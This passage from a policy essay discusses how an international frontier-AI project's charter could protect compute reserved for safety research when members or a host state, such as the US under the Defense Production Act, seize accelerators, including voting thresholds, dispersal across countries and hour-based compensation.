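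The panel should also be limited to making estimates, with the decision left to the members. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the people who estimate risk from those who decide how to respond, because a decision-maker may skew the estimate to fit a preferred policy. For a rival's advance, an intelligence body with no stake in faster development could report how close the rival was. The panel could estimate how many days the seizure would gain and how much safety research would be lost. The members would see both estimates before voting.

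The required majority could rise with the length of the seizure. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for reversible decisions and supermajorities for those that may be irreversible. Losing safety compute for two weeks is mostly reversible if the project promptly makes up the lost time, but losing it for six months in a close race is not. Forethought's draft requires the project to follow a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. Members could put the clause's detailed terms in that policy and keep the guarantee itself in the treaty.

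### When a host state takes the hardware

None of these procedures would bind a government that used its own law to seize the machines. The most relevant such law is the US Defense Production Act. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that it lets the president put government orders first and control the distribution of materials, services and facilities essential to national defence. Read literally, the act might let the government monopolise the compute needed for frontier training, but whether that would work in practice is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

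The hypothetical project would have 50,000 of its 100,000 accelerators in the United States. If the US government took them all, the safety teams would keep 10,000 accelerators if the rule for outages were a pro rata cut, or 20,000 if it were a fixed floor. The charter should say that the floor applies in this case, because otherwise a government taking compute for its own models would also shrink the safety research that could make those models less dangerous.

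Placing the reserved accelerators outside the United States would keep them beyond the direct reach of an American order, but the new host country would have emergency powers of its own. Spreading them across four countries, with 5,000 in each, would limit the loss from any single seizure to a quarter of the share, but it would also slow or prevent experiments that need more than 5,000 closely connected accelerators.

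If the project hired an American company to develop its models, an order under the Act might redirect that company's engineers even if the reserved chips were in Japan or the Netherlands. Forethought's two-thirds rule for decrypting the project's models could stop the United States from using them on seized chips, but it could also lock the safety teams out of the models they were studying unless the charter guaranteed the teams continued access.

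Kill switches would help little, because using them would also deprive the safety teams of accelerators. A better remedy would be to treat a host state's seizure as that member's own use of the preemption clause. If the United States took 10,000 reserved accelerators for six months, it would owe 43.8 million accelerator-hours at a ratio of 1, and the project could deduct them from the computing time it would otherwise give the US government. If the United States refused to make up the hours, it would be breaking a specific promise to its allies, some of which supply the machines and materials it needs to make more chips.
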